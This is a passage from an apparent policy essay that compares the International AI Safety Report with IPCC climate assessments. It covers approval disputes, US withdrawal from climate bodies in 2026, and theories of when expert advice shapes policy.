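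The dispute did not stop others from using the IPCC's work. De Pryck and Hulme note that campaigners have started to use approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. In December 2019, a year after Katowice, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on an earlier IPCC assessment when it ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Approval helps in such cases because a government cannot easily dispute science that its own delegates approved. The effect on emissions is less encouraging. During the Katowice conference, scientists estimated that global emissions from fossil fuels and industry would grow by more than 2% that year.

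Nobody is known to have fought like this over the Report in Paris or New Delhi, which is probably a sign of its weak formal standing. The UNFCCC had asked for the 1.5°C report, so its members had to respond to it under an agenda item. The ministers in Seoul looked forward to Bengio's findings but did not oblige any later summit to respond to them.

### An assessment the president did not believe

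American law requires the federal government to produce a National Climate Assessment at least every four years. Thirteen agencies prepared the fourth. Its second volume, published on 23 November 2018, warned of growing risks to health, safety and the economy. When reporters asked Donald Trump about the economic costs, he replied, "I don't believe it" (AP, 2018).

His officials criticised the assessment but do not seem to have changed it. Thomas and Schwarber, science policy analysts, found no indication that the administration had interfered in its production. Many people suspected that officials had published it early, on the day after Thanksgiving, so that fewer people would notice. The administration said the assessment relied on an "extreme" scenario, but Thomas and Schwarber (2018) point out that it considered a range of scenarios. The law required the government to publish findings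 that the president rejected, but could not make him act on them.

In 2019, New York's legislators passed a climate law whose opening findings cited both the IPCC and the federal research programme behind the assessment for the claim that the world needed deep cuts in emissions by mid-century. The figures they gave were older than the 2018 volume, so the law is better evidence of legislators' respect for such assessments in general than of that volume's influence. California did much the same with AI in 2025.

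Federal agencies were more exposed. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency drew on IPCC and American assessments to find that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The finding remained in force throughout Trump's first term, but in his second the agency set out to repeal it. The legal duty to produce assessments also proved weaker than it had looked in 2018. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the scientists writing the next assessment, and that summer it took down the website that held the earlier ones. A legal duty protects an assessment only if officials comply or can be made to. No American law requires anything similar for AI, so CAISI could legally stop publishing its results.

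### Leaving the climate bodies

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (White House, 2026), which ordered US withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the UNFCCC (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, 2026). The order followed a review he had requested eleven months earlier, according to the Canadian think tank IISD (2026).

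JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that many of the bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". The objection to "global governance" is consistent with the US refusal to back the Report four weeks later, although officials were not talking about the Report.

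Leaving the IPCC is legally simpler than leaving the UNFCCC. Under the IPCC's procedures, any country in the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization is a member. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) quotes the order's definition of withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding". The United States is still in the United Nations, so a later president could probably send delegates to the IPCC again. The UNFCCC is a treaty, and it is less clear whether a president can leave it without Congress.

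Less than a year after the American departure, it is too early to know whether courts or other governments will use the IPCC's findings any less. The existing reports are unchanged, and American delegates have given up the chance to weaken the next summary. However, a future administration can tell a judge that the United States never approved that summary. The IPCC also loses American money. The United States fared better with the Report, since it commented on drafts of the 2026 edition before declining to back it.

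### Which experts governments listen to

Political scientists have long studied when expert advice changes policy. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) argues that when a problem is complex and uncertain, a government's idea of its own interests can depend on how specialists describe the problem. He calls networks of such specialists "epistemic communities". Their members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and policy aims. They can explain a problem to governments, frame the debate and propose solutions.

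Cross (2013) notes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the idea of epistemic communities had developed little over those twenty years, and that most research consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists. This is a reason for caution, because someone studying a single case may well choose one in which the experts succeeded.

The hundred or so people who write the Report only partly fit Haas's definition, since they disagree about loss of control and recommend no policies together. Bengio and the few colleagues who also worked on the California report or the EU's Code of Practice form a smaller network that fits better, because they proposed rules in those documents. If Haas is right, it is more useful to ask which governments appointed these people than which ones cited the Report. His theory also implies that specialists can shape a government's view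 of its interests only if it consults them, and the Trump administration consulted its own advisers instead.

### Is the Report relevant, credible and legitimate?

In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Mitchell and colleagues argue that science is more likely to influence action when its potential users consider it relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible and legitimate. Legitimate here means that the experts produced it fairly and considered different interests. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) introduce a book that applies this idea to global environmental assessments. Improving one quality can damage another. For example, line-by-line approval makes an IPCC summary more legitimate to governments, but it can also remove the statements most relevant to their negotiations.

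The Report's relevance varies widely between governments. It was high in California, where the governor had asked for such evidence, and lower in London, where ministers had AISI's own tests. In a country with no AI developers and few specialists, a review of frontier risks may not address the questions officials have. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition to those risks, which probably made it more relevant to a few governments and less relevant to many others.

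The Report's greatest strength is its credibility. Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047, and Balaraman Ravindran, a defender of the New Delhi summit, both took it seriously, and even the American government has not publicly disputed a finding. The main threat to that credibility is that the Report goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition's account of loss of control was out of date within months.

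The Report's weakest point is its legitimacy, and no single change would satisfy everyone, because a change that reassures some governments may put off others. Governments that were not at Bletchley may see the Report as a British project and find the UN Panel fairer, but the American delegate objected specifically to the Panel's UN mandate.

The three qualities explain past events more easily than they predict new ones. Whenever a government ignores an assessment, someone can conclude afterwards that the assessment lacked one of them. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to ask officials what they think of the Report before those officials decide whether to use it. The American refusal still fits the theory fairly well, since the administration's behaviour points to a problem with legitimacy rather than credibility.

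### Where the comparison fails

The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990 and had nearly three decades to build its reputation before the argument in Katowice. The Report's first full edition is not yet two years old. A lack of court cases or laws that cite it may therefore only reflect how long cases and legislation take.

The evidence on AI risk is also less settled than the evidence on climate change. In the 1.5°C summary, scientists estimated that people had already caused about 1.0°C of warming, and that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. Bengio and his colleagues cannot give a comparable estimate for loss of control. A judge can compare a country's emissions with a scientific target, but the Report offers no such target for AI.

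AI also changes too fast for the IPCC's procedures, which normally give experts eight weeks to review a first draft, and governments and experts at least eight more to review the second, before delegates meet. The 2025 International AI Safety Report needed a late note about o3 about eight weeks after its cut-off date for evidence. If governments had approved the report line by line, they would probably have endorsed a description of models that companies had already replaced.

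Every country produces greenhouse gases, so a Dutch court or the New York legislature can apply climate science to emissions within its own borders. Most leading AI developers, however, are in the United States and China. Other governments can regulate what those companies sell in their markets, as the EU does, but they have much less control over how the companies train models or use them internally. An American refusal therefore matters more for AI than for the climate. California also has unusual power because many of the companies are based there.
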